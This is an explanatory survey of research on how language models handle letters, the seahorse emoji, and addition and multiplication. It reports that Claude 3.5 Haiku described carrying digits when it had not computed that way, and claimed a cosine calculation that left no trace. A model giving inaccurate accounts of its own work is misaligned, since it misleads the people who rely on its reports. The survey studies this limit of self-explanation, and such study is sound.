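| Mask sensitive numbers | 54 | 96 | 59 | 98 |
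| Find five in a row on a diagonal | 30 | 81 | 34 | 94 |

The first two rows show that being good at one task doesn't guarantee being good at a related one. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 could usually break a text into keystrokes, but neither could ever rebuild a text from a log that included backspaces. Rebuilding it requires keeping track of a string that changes with every key, and a model that answers at once can't write out the intermediate steps.

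The effect of reasoning is easier to judge from DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which share a base model, than from GPT-4 and GPT-5, which differ in much more than reasoning. R1, the reasoning model, did better on every task in the table, but its answers to the keystroke questions averaged 2,102 tokens, against 21 for V3. R1 did worse on a separate task, drawing a table with aligned columns, where it succeeded 23.9% of the time and V3 41.0%. On the ciphers, even the reasoning models were exactly right less than half the time. Their answers were on average 96% similar to the correct ones, but a single wrong letter counted as a failure.

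Hou and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning keeps helping. They made a small reasoning model with seven billion parameters spend a set number of tokens on the biological sequences, inserting "Wait" if it began to stop early and cutting it off if it ran over. Its answers improved up to about 500 tokens, levelled off, then got worse beyond about 2,000. This pattern may not hold for stronger models, because this one converted no sequences correctly in the main test. OpenAI's o4-mini did better on every task at high reasoning effort than at low, with its score on diagonals rising from 42% to 97%.

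In the last experiment, Hou and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from Qwen 2.5 7B's internal state at a string's last token, how often each character occurs in the string. The probes did poorly on the embeddings, where the last token does not yet carry information from earlier tokens, and much better after two or three layers. They recovered the counts best from normal words and special symbols, less well from misspelled words and worst from random letters. Yet the same model produced a correct keystroke log for only 2% of texts and never rebuilt a text from one. As with letter counting, its internal states contained more information about characters than its answers did, though the probes may again have relied partly on string length.

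### Giving the model letters

Instead of waiting for a model to memorize its tokens, developers can change what it receives. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tried the cheapest way, which needs no training at all. A tokenizer's vocabulary includes single characters, so a program can pass a word to the model letter by letter. Llama 3.1 8B had not seen text cut like this in training, but it improved on all four tasks they designed:

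| Task | Usual tokens (%) | New split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Find words to fit an acronym | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choose the right description of some code | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Add and subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 |

For the arithmetic, they grouped the digits in threes from the right, which has the same effect as the commas that Singh and Strouse used.

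Letter-by-letter input does not help with every task that involves letters. On CUTE, which tests whether models can spell words and insert, delete and swap letters and words, it lowered Llama's score from 68.0 to 52.7, and two other models also did worse. Across 20 benchmarks, Llama kept 79.4% of its usual performance with this input. Zheng and colleagues found that models treat text split into single letters as if it were full of misspellings. Models not trained to follow instructions even imitated the apparent misspellings, writing words like "haviin" and "hoome".

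Splitting only the word in question would probably be better. Some users have proposed a tool that a model could call to split any word into letters, but the model would have to recognise that it needed the tool.

A more thorough remedy is to convert the whole model to bytes, the units in which computers store text, roughly one per letter in English. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, did this with Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the large middle stack of layers and replaced the parts at either end. A small network at the front now reads bytes and groups them into patches about the size of tokens, and another at the back turns the result into bytes again. They first froze the middle layers while the new parts learned to imitate the original model. Then they trained everything together so that the middle layers could learn to use the letters.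 This second stage used 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of what training such a model normally takes.

The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the university's announcement, its last author Valentin Hofmann gives spelling a word backwards as an example of what the converted models do better. The preprint has these scores from before and after the conversion:

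| Test | Olmo 3 7B (tokens) | Bolmo 7B (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| CUTE: characters, English | 56.9 | 78.6 |
| EXECUTE: characters, other languages | 55.1 | 71.6 |
| Science questions, multiple choice | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 73.1 | 68.0 |
| MATH: harder mathematics | 37.5 | 29.8 |
| HumanEval: programming, one attempt | 49.0 | 40.6 |

Part of the gain on CUTE may come from practice, because Minixhofer and colleagues added 75 million tokens of similar exercises to the training data. To check this, they trained the original Olmo 3 further on the same data, and Bolmo still did better. But three other byte-level models, trained from scratch by their developers, scored only 50.8 to 54.2 on CUTE, below the token-based Olmo 3. A model with access to the letters evidently still needs sufficient training in using them. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the losses in other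 subjects to the additional training rather than to the bytes.

All of these studies score models' answers, not their predictions about those answers, so the improvements are in ability. Self-assessment could look better as a side effect. Suppose a model is always 100% sure of its answer. If its accuracy rises from 56.9% to 78.6%, its overconfidence falls from 43 percentage points to 21, even though its stated confidence hasn't changed. Its AUROC stays at 0.5. There is also no obvious reason why conversion to bytes should correct a model's descriptions of itself. Bolmo's middle layers come from a model that read tokens, and if that model had learned to say that it reads tokens, the converted model might still say so.

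### The seahorse emoji

In 2025 many chatbots offered to write a seahorse emoji, which does not exist in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. When a user asked GPT-5 for one, it produced a unicorn and then a dragon, marked the dragon as wrong, and went on to produce merpeople, a shrimp and a horse. It then gave a jellyfish as its final answer and retracted that too.

Theia Vogel (2025), in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, used a technique called the logit lens to look for the cause inside the model. The technique applies the model's output step to the values in its intermediate layers to see which tokens they correspond to. In the late layers, those values amounted to "seahorse" plus "emoji". The same kind of combination works for animals that have an emoji, such as "horse" plus "emoji". Spicker (2026) summarises the analysis in *The Model Has No Seahorse*.

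The trouble starts after the last layer. The output step holds a list of values for every token in the vocabulary, and it compares each list with the model's final state by multiplying the matching values and adding up the results. The better the match, the higher the score. An invented example with only three values shows what happens. Say the final state is 3 for "sea", 2 for "horse" and 4 for "emoji":

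| Candidate | Sea | Horse | Emoji | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 64% |
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 24% |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 9% |
| Dog emoji | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3% |

A seahorse emoji would have scored 9, well above the others, but there isn't one, so the fish has the highest score. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a similar explanation by Brian Huang, which also ends with a fish. In a real model, an emoji may take several tokens, so choosing one can take more than one forward pass.

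This step does not show whether the best match is a good one, because the probabilities only compare the candidates with each other and always add up to 100%. Spicker writes that a model produces the substitute as confidently as it would an exact match. That may be too strong, since in the example the fish has a probability of 64%, while a real seahorse emoji would have had 83%. But the probability also spreads out when several answers are equally good, so a spread does not necessarily mean that the right symbol is missing.

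The model can detect the mistake only on the next pass. Until then, its internal state represents a seahorse emoji, and no layer comes after the output step to check which token was selected. Once the fish is part of the text, the next pass processes it like any other token, along with the earlier sentence saying that a seahorse would follow. A likely continuation is then "wait, that's a fish". The model tries again and fails for the same reason, though the earlier wrong answers make it more likely to give a different one.

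This explains why models write the wrong symbol better than it explains why they say the emoji exists. Vogel suggests that they may say so because so many people in their training text believe it, or that models and people may both have reasonably inferred it from the many other sea creatures that have emoji. Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but it was rejected in 2018. I see no conflict between the two causes, since a false belief leads the model to start writing the emoji and the output step determines which symbol appears.

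The belief that a seahorse emoji exists is the more basic error, because a model whose vocabulary includes single bytes can in principle write any character that has a Unicode number, and a seahorse emoji has none.

Futurism took the episode as a sign that ChatGPT will distort the truth to give users an answer they like. That might explain the first "yes", but it hardly explains why the model then produced a string of symbols and rejected each one.

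A model could explain the error and still make it. When one user asked ChatGPT why language models think there is a seahorse emoji, it reasonably answered that people in its training text think so too. It then added as a fun fact that Unicode does have one, and began producing the usual series of wrong animal emoji. When another user put the question to GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, it replied after nearly two minutes that no such emoji exists. A model that reasons first can make failed attempts and read them before the user sees an answer.

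## Adding 36 and 59: how Claude explained its own arithmetic

A model can also get an answer right and then describe a method it did not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers traced the computation behind the answer and found that the model had used a different method.

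### Tracing a sum through the model

A model's neurons are hard to interpret directly because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million components called features. Few features are active at any one time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as a particular word or a step in an argument.

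To find out what a feature does in arithmetic, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 addition problems that pair two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature that responds to sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, while one that responds when the second number ends in 9 appears as evenly spaced stripes.

Next, they worked back from the answer to the question, calculating how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others. This produced a kind of wiring diagram for a single prompt. The diagram describes the substitute, so they also tested such diagrams on Claude itself by suppressing some of the features and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

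The substitute only approximates the model, and the diagrams gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published, including this sum, are among the successes.

### Two paths to 95

Haiku works on the size of the sum and on its last digit at the same time. The features along each path have roughly these meanings:

| Step | Size of the sum | Last digit |
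|---|---|---|
| Read a number | near 57 | ends in 9 |
| Combine the two numbers | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Result | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The labels on the size path are approximate, which is why 59 appears as both "near 57" and "near 60". The last-digit path is exact, and its middle step works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model has such entries for other pairs of digits.

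The model needs both paths to get the answer. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, and the next closest is 85, which is 7 away. Any estimate within four of 95 would lead to the same answer. The model doesn't have to carry the one, because the estimate is of the whole sum and so already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as though both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the two paths don't fully explain how Haiku adds.

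The same features are also used for addition when the text doesn't present an arithmetic problem. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for 6 + 9 was active, and when Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

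### Why the explanation differs

Lindsey and colleagues traced the 95 in the conversation and found the same features as when Haiku completes a bare sum, which suggests that it adds the same way in both cases.

The model's account was partly right, since it does combine the 6 with the 9 to get the last digit. But nothing in the trace corresponds to carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain addition from people's written explanations, which usually describe carrying. It learns to add by predicting the results of sums. Training adjusts the model's internal connections to make the right results more probable, and tends to keep whatever arrangement does this. No text describes that arrangement, so the model has nothing to imitate when someone asks about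 it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, is more cautious, saying only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference. The caution seems right, because the trace shows how Haiku arrived at 95 but not how it produced the sentence about carrying.

### Dials and digits in other models

Researchers have described how several other models add, and none of the descriptions matches the school method either. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three open models with six to eight billion parameters. Across all sums of two numbers below 100, Llama 3.1 8B was right 98.0% of the time, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

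Inside these models, a number has a position on a line, which represents its size, and a position on each of several circles. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The circles work like clock dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks, on which counting starts again from zero after a full turn. To add 59 to 36, the model in effect turns each dial from the position of 36 by the amount for 59:

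| Marks on the dial | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The largest dial alone could identify 95, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The dial with two marks has odd and even numbers on opposite sides, which separates 95 from both. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the AI research company Goodfire, suggests that models have the small dials for this reason, though it calls the question open.

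To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with a wrong first number, then overwrote its internal state for that number with the helix for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Copying in the model's complete state for the right number raised the score by 8.34, so the helix contains most of the information the model uses to add.

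The researchers could not find out how the model combines two helices into a third. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities, such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They found weaker evidence for the method in Llama than in the other two models, and they think a model may use this method together with others.

Llama 3.1 8B uses similar dials for questions about the calendar. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass, instead of using the more obvious dial with twelve marks. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18 does the adding, and the same neurons add weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

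Some of the model's mistakes with months come from the last step, converting the sum into a month. For example, it gave the wrong month for "twenty months after October" although it had computed the right sum, 30. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal result from such failed questions into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the right sum 63% of the time. To change the model's answers by turning the dials, they had to enlarge the dials to ten times their natural size, which suggests that other parts of the model also affect the result.

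*Modular Arithmetic* describes addition in terms of digits, with separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In one experiment, the model was about to give 578 as the answer to 347 + 231. The researchers replaced the activity of its units neurons with activity recorded while it was solving 261 + 512 = 773, and the answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, swaps like this produced the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

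None of those sums involved a carry. When *Modular Arithmetic* took the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, the answer shifted mainly towards 572 and much less towards 582. The units digit changed, but no 1 moved into the tens. If the model handles carries, it probably does so somewhere else.

In each of these descriptions, the model splits the sum into parts and works on them in parallel, and one part determines the last digit. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that several kinds of language model, as well as older word embeddings, represent numbers with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

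Haiku gets the tens digit from a rough estimate of the whole sum, while Llama 3 8B gets it from neurons that specialise in tens. The findings also differ on how much of the model takes part. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found make up about 0.2% of one layer, while the digit groups in Llama 3 8B made up 60.3% of the neurons in an average layer.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the model's internal values, while *Modular Arithmetic* selected neurons by how well their activity distinguished one digit sum from another. The description of addition tends to depend on the method used, and a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could count as evidence for either description.

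Not every model has these shared parts. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a Llama model with one billion parameters after further training on arithmetic. The model's internal state contained the last digit of each number, but hardly any trace of the last digit of their sum.

### How much one wrong account proves

The studies of other models examined how they add, not how they describe their addition. The evidence that a model misdescribes its addition therefore comes from one sum in one small model, and it doesn't follow that every account a model gives is wrong. In the same research, Claude wrote out its steps for finding the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that it did compute the square root of 64 along the way. But for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no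 sign of.

An account can also be correct by luck. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a genuine report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. A model may say that it is a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting anything. Similarly, a model that did carry the 1 would probably have given the same explanation as Haiku. To test whether an explanation depends on the method, researchers would have to change the method and see whether the explanation changes too.

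Models may be able to learn to explain their own computations faithfully. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make decisions long before they could report on them faithfully, an ability that then appeared suddenly. This fits the view that doing and explaining are separate skills, but suggests that the gap between them need not be permanent. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pursues this directly by training models to describe their internal mechanisms.

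People have limited access to their own calculations too. Someone who has memorised that 6 + 9 is 15 can't say how their brain retrieves it, and may well say they carried the 1 when they got the answer some other way. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) opens with the observation that people can access only a small fraction of their brain's activity. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers argue that language models have a similar division, and can report some of their internal representations but can't access most of their processing.

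The comparison makes Haiku's mistake look less strange, but a person who adds on paper can usually remember carrying the 1, because it was a deliberate step. Haiku answered in one word, so it had no written steps to look back on.

Haiku said "I added" and "carried", so a reader would naturally take its reply as a report of what it had done, even though "how did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification. The school method is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95.

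### When the model writes out the carrying

Haiku described carrying only after it had answered, so the description could not have affected the result. A model that writes the steps first can use them to reach its answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested how much this matters in Olmo 3 7B.

Dalton compared versions of the model saved after three successive stages of training. In the first stage the model imitated example answers, in the second it learned which of two answers people or other models prefer, and in the third it practised by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each version added numbers of two, four and six digits, with and without written steps. These are the percentages of correct answers:

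| Version of the model | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 79.1 | 84.1 |
| After learning preferences | 83.3 | 80.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 86.9 | 93.1 |

Only the last version gained significantly from writing out steps, and its gain was not significantly larger than the first version's. The figures also leave out problems where the model did not finish its answer, and the last version did not finish about a quarter of its problems.

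Dalton then gave each version steps that another version had written. All three did best with steps from the last version, and they did about equally well when given the same steps. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the steps the model writes more than its ability to use them.

To test whether carrying mattered, Dalton let the model write part of a solution and then hid certain steps from it. Hiding the step that used a carry did little more damage than hiding a random step. But the carry usually also appears in the step before, for instance where the tens add up to 12. When Dalton hid both steps, the last version changed the digit affected by the carry significantly more often than when two random steps were hidden. Other digits changed too, so the loss of the carry may not be the only cause.

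The model also holds information about carries that it has not written down. Linear probes could detect from its internal state whether a column had a carry, about equally well in the first and last versions. But Dalton could not reliably change the answer by altering that information. The better of two methods produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 cases with the last version, and the other never did. The model may not use this information, or it may store it in a form that these methods can't isolate.

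Written carrying does seem to be part of how this model reaches its answer, rather than only an explanation it gives afterwards. But the model doesn't follow the school method as strictly as a program would. Carrying produces the units digit first, so writing the answer from right to left should make addition easier, yet the last version's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9% when the prompt asked for this order. The unfamiliar order and the different sums used in the two tests may explain some of the drop.

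### Predicting success without knowing the method

Describing a method and predicting success require separate kinds of self-knowledge. Many people cannot explain how they keep a bicycle upright but know that they won't fall off. A model could likewise learn that it nearly always gets two-digit sums right while being wrong about how it does them. Conversely, someone who knows the rules of long multiplication may underestimate how often they make mistakes. Haiku's answer was correct and the example includes no prediction of success, so it is not evidence of overconfidence.

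A model's wrong account of how it adds can lead to a wrong forecast of its accuracy. The school method repeats one simple step in every column, so a forecast based on it would predict almost the same accuracy on long sums as on short ones. In Dalton's results, the three versions of Olmo got between 97.7% and 99.6% of two-digit sums right. If every column had the same independent chance of error, they should have got 93% to 99% of six-digit sums right, but they got only 60.4% to 72.8%. A forecast based on past results with six-digit sums would have been much closer, however the model explained its method.

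## Multiplying long numbers without a calculator

Addition gets harder for a language model as the numbers get longer, and multiplication gets harder much faster. To add two numbers, a model combines one pair of digits in each column, but to multiply them it has to combine every digit of one with every digit of the other, and then carry.

### One product, column by column

Take 4,738 × 6,291. Each digit of the first number meets each digit of the second, which makes sixteen single-digit products. The units column gets only 8 × 1. The tens column gets 8 × 9 and 3 × 1, because units times tens gives tens, and so on:

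| Place | Products | Column sum | Carried in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8×1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Tens | 8×9 + 3×1 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 8×2 + 3×9 + 7×1 | 50 | 7 | 57 | 7 |
| Thousands | 8×6 + 3×2 + 7×9 + 4×1 | 121 | 5 | 126 | 6 |
| Ten thousands | 3×6 + 7×2 + 4×9 | 68 | 12 | 80 | 0 |
| Hundred thousands | 7×6 + 4×2 | 50 | 8 | 58 | 8 |
| Millions | 4×6 | 24 | 5 | 29 | 9 |
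| Ten millions | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Read from the bottom up, the last column gives 29,806,758.

The last digit and rough size of this answer are easy to compute. The last digit depends only on 8 × 1, so it is 8. Rounding the numbers to 4,700 and 6,300 gives a product of 29,610,000, which is within 0.7% of the answer and has the right first two digits.

Neither shortcut helps with the middle digits. The 0 in the ten-thousands place depends on the three products in its column and on a carry of 12, which depends on all ten products in the columns to the right. If the carry were 11, the column would total 79 instead of 80. The answer would then be 29,796,758, which has two wrong digits but is off by only 0.03%.

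In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) calculated how well the first and last digits of two four-digit numbers predict the digits of their product. The last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the product. Their first digits remove 79% of the uncertainty about the product's first digit, but only 9% about its second.

### Why length costs so much

In long multiplication, the number of single-digit products grows with the square of the numbers' length. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 products, two eight-digit numbers 64, and two fifteen-digit numbers 225. Adding two fifteen-digit numbers takes only fifteen column sums.

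A forward pass can compute many of these products at once, because they don't depend on each other. The carries are harder because they move from right to left, while a model normally writes its answer from left to right. Even the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied. For example, 3,162 × 3,162 is 9,998,244, but 3,163 × 3,163 is 10,004,569. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) make the same point with a pair of twenty-digit numbers in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*. A model with three-digit tokens has even more to work out at the start, because it has to produce the first three digits of the product in the table, 298, as a single token.

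Multiplication also has counting hidden inside it. To count the ones in 1011, put a zero between neighbouring digits and multiply by 1,010,101:

1,000,101 × 1,010,101 = 1,010,203,020,201

The middle digit, 3, is the number of ones. Longer strings need more zeros between the digits, but the trick works for any length. A single forward pass can't tell whether an arbitrarily long string has an odd or even number of ones, so it can't always find the middle digit of an arbitrarily long product. The digits the model has already written may help, though they don't include the carries.

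Writing out the steps removes this limit but gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If each single-digit product had an independent 1% chance of error, all of them would be right 85% of the time when multiplying two four-digit numbers, 53% for eight-digit numbers and 10% for fifteen-digit numbers. Dziri and colleagues proved a general version of this argument and suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on such tasks.

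In early 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of products of three-digit numbers right and ChatGPT got 55%. After training on about 1.8 million products, GPT-3 did almost perfectly on numbers of the lengths it had trained on and failed on longer ones. Writing out the steps did not fix this, and right answers did not always come from those steps. When a model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one error in the working. These measurements are now mainly of historical interest.

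### Teaching a small model to multiply

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers only on four-digit multiplication. The models wrote the units digit first, an order that suits carrying. A two-layer model trained on 80,800 solved problems got 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the whole products. A twelve-layer model did no better. The two-layer model quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits between the first and the hundreds (9, 8, 0 and 6 in 29,806,758).

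Another two-layer model got all 1,000 test problems right. Its training examples at first included written steps. Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens of these steps on each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained, and by then the model could multiply without writing out any steps.

Its first layer processes one pair of digits at a time and stores information about their product at earlier positions in the text. The second layer collects the products needed for the current column. For the hundreds digit in the table, these are 8 × 2, 3 × 9 and 7 × 1. A linear probe could read the column's total, including the carry, much more accurately from this model than from the one that failed.

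Bai and colleagues then trained a model without written steps but with the extra task of predicting each column's total, and it reached 99%. A two-layer model can therefore learn four-digit multiplication, but it did not do so through ordinary training. Size may still matter more than their comparison suggests, since they mention an earlier two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after ordinary fine-tuning.

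Larger models that had already learned language show a similar pattern. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on products of three- to five-digit numbers. Both models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but their accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. Deng and colleagues conclude that models first learn the shortcuts that need the fewest input digits, and add more complicated ones only as training requires them.

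Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependency, the need to combine digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues instead that the distance comes from writing numbers in a line. Wei put the single-digit products of two binary numbers on a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the step from numbers of two to six binary digits. It then multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits (about 1,233 decimal digits) without a mistake in the test.

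This network had two advantages over a language model that answers immediately: the grid already contained every single-digit product, and the network could apply its rule 4,106 times for the longest numbers. A transformer given the same grid learned to do one step perfectly but failed when it had to repeat the step. Wei's result is a good argument that multiplication is simple when the number of steps can grow with the length of the numbers, but a single forward pass doesn't allow that growth.

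### Accuracy by length in 2026

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how long the numbers can be before models fail. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on algebra problems, including 50 multiplications at each of six lengths. They instructed the models to write out their steps. The models they call "frontier" stayed above 50% accuracy through eight-digit numbers, while smaller ones collapsed at four digits, and all seven failed at fifteen.

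The models tested were old by late 2026. The two best at multiplication, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were both from 2024. Patil and colleagues also scored leniently, accepting any answer within 0.5% of the right one. The wrong product 29,796,758 would have passed, and so would 4,740 × 6,290, which is 29,814,600. The test therefore can't distinguish exact multiplication from careful rounding. The lenient scoring also makes the failure at fifteen digits more surprising, since a model needed only the right length and the first few digits to pass. The models may have lost track of the number of digits, or the scoring program may have misread some answers.

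Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, required exact answers. They predict accuracy from a measure they call arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in the two numbers times the number of those digits that are not zero. The two numbers multiplied in the table have eight digits in total, none of them zero, so the load is 64. Replacing 4,738 with 4,000 would reduce it to 40. For two numbers of n digits without zeros, the load is 4n², so it grows with the square of the length, as does the number of single-digit products.

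For each model, Balter and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer at each load. Applied to numbers without zeros, the curves predict these percentages:

| Model | Load at which accuracy is 50% | Three digits | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 91 | 18 | under 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 90 | 21 | under 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 99 | 68 | under 1 |
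| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 98 | 67 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 74 | 97 | 72 | 8 |

These are smoothed estimates, and individual problems of the same load can be easier or harder.

Balter and colleagues do not say whether the models could write out steps, but the results of the one model that did far better suggest that this matters a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to make them only at about 360, which is roughly the load of multiplying two ten-digit numbers. It used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took over an hour on a set of problems that the others finished in minutes.

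GPT-4o mini scored 100% on eight-digit numbers in Patil and colleagues' study, while the larger GPT-4o would get fewer than one in five four-digit products right on Balter and colleagues' curve. The lenient scoring probably explains much of this gap, and the written steps may explain some of the rest.

Average accuracy also doesn't show at what size a model makes its first mistake. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes the zero-error horizon to measure this. For multiplication, it is the largest n for which a model correctly multiplies every pair of numbers up to n. The model must answer with only the integer, so it can't show any steps.

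### What wrong products look like

In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day examined the mistakes of five small open models on 16,991 products, from one-digit numbers up to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. The models could write only ten tokens, enough for the answer but not for any working. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average.

The wrong digits followed a pattern too. In the tens column, Qwen3.5-2B usually replaced an odd digit with another odd one and an even digit with another even one. In the table, it would be more likely to turn the 5 into a 3 or a 7 than into a 4 or a 6. Random errors would do this about 44% of the time:

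| Model | Products correct (%) | Tens-digit errors that stay odd or even (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4 | 67.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0 | 45.2 |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models keep track of odd and even more reliably than of the exact digit, though they did not look inside the models to check. Their suggestion would fit the research on addition, where models represent numbers partly on a dial with two marks. The effect is absent in Gemma and Llama, possibly because those models were wrong so often that their errors were close to guesses.

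Qwen3.5-2B made a different kind of mistake in the higher digits. Of the wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by exactly one, as they would be after a small carrying error. Products with more carries were also generally harder. Earlier research on long additions had found that errors cluster where the amount to be carried is close to a whole number, but Bolton and colleagues found no such pattern in multiplication.

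Models that write out their steps can make other mistakes. Balter and colleagues trained two Qwen models to use a particular multiplication method and found that this mostly made them worse. Where they could identify a cause, the model had left out part of the product. They found no dropped carries. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), however, lists carry errors among the mistakes of small models that wrote out four-digit multiplications. It also lists single wrong digits, often close to the right ones, and pairs of neighbouring wrong digits.

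### Why a wrong product gives no warning

Most people would check 29,796,758 as the answer to 4,738 × 6,291 by rounding, and they would miss the error because it has the right number of digits, the right last digit and nearly the right size. A misspelling is easier to notice because it looks odd to a reader who knows the word, while hardly anyone knows the product of these two numbers by sight.

Casting out nines is a better check. The digits of 6,291 add up to 18, so it and all its multiples are divisible by 9. The digits of 29,796,758 add up to 53, which is not divisible by 9, so the answer must be wrong. The check takes little work, but it misses some errors, such as two swapped digits, and few people would think to do it when the answer looks fine.

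A model could use the same check if it wrote out the steps, but nothing in an ordinary answer prompts it to. It produces the first digits easily, and each digit it writes becomes part of the text, with no mark of whether the model computed it or guessed.

The probabilities do give some warning of errors. Gambardella and colleagues ran open models repeatedly with random parts switched off and recorded the average probability of the correct digit. On products of two five-digit numbers, Mistral 7B gave the correct first digit a probability of 0.99 but the correct last digit only 0.22. The model evidently did not use the last-digit shortcut well, though Deng and colleagues' models had learned it from practice. A high probability for the first digit is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the answer.

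When Gambardella and colleagues supplied all the earlier digits correctly, the probability of the correct last digit rose to 0.55, even though the last digit doesn't depend on them. They suggest that a model's internal state depends on whether its answer so far is right. Alternatively, the models may have lost track of the answer's length. In the researchers' main example, 592 × 392, two Llama models were most likely to output the marker that ends the answer where the last digit should have been.

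These signals appear while the model is answering, which is too late to help it decide whether to try. Few studies appear to have models predict their accuracy on multiplication before they start, and none of the experiments above did. The closest work asks models whether they need a calculator.

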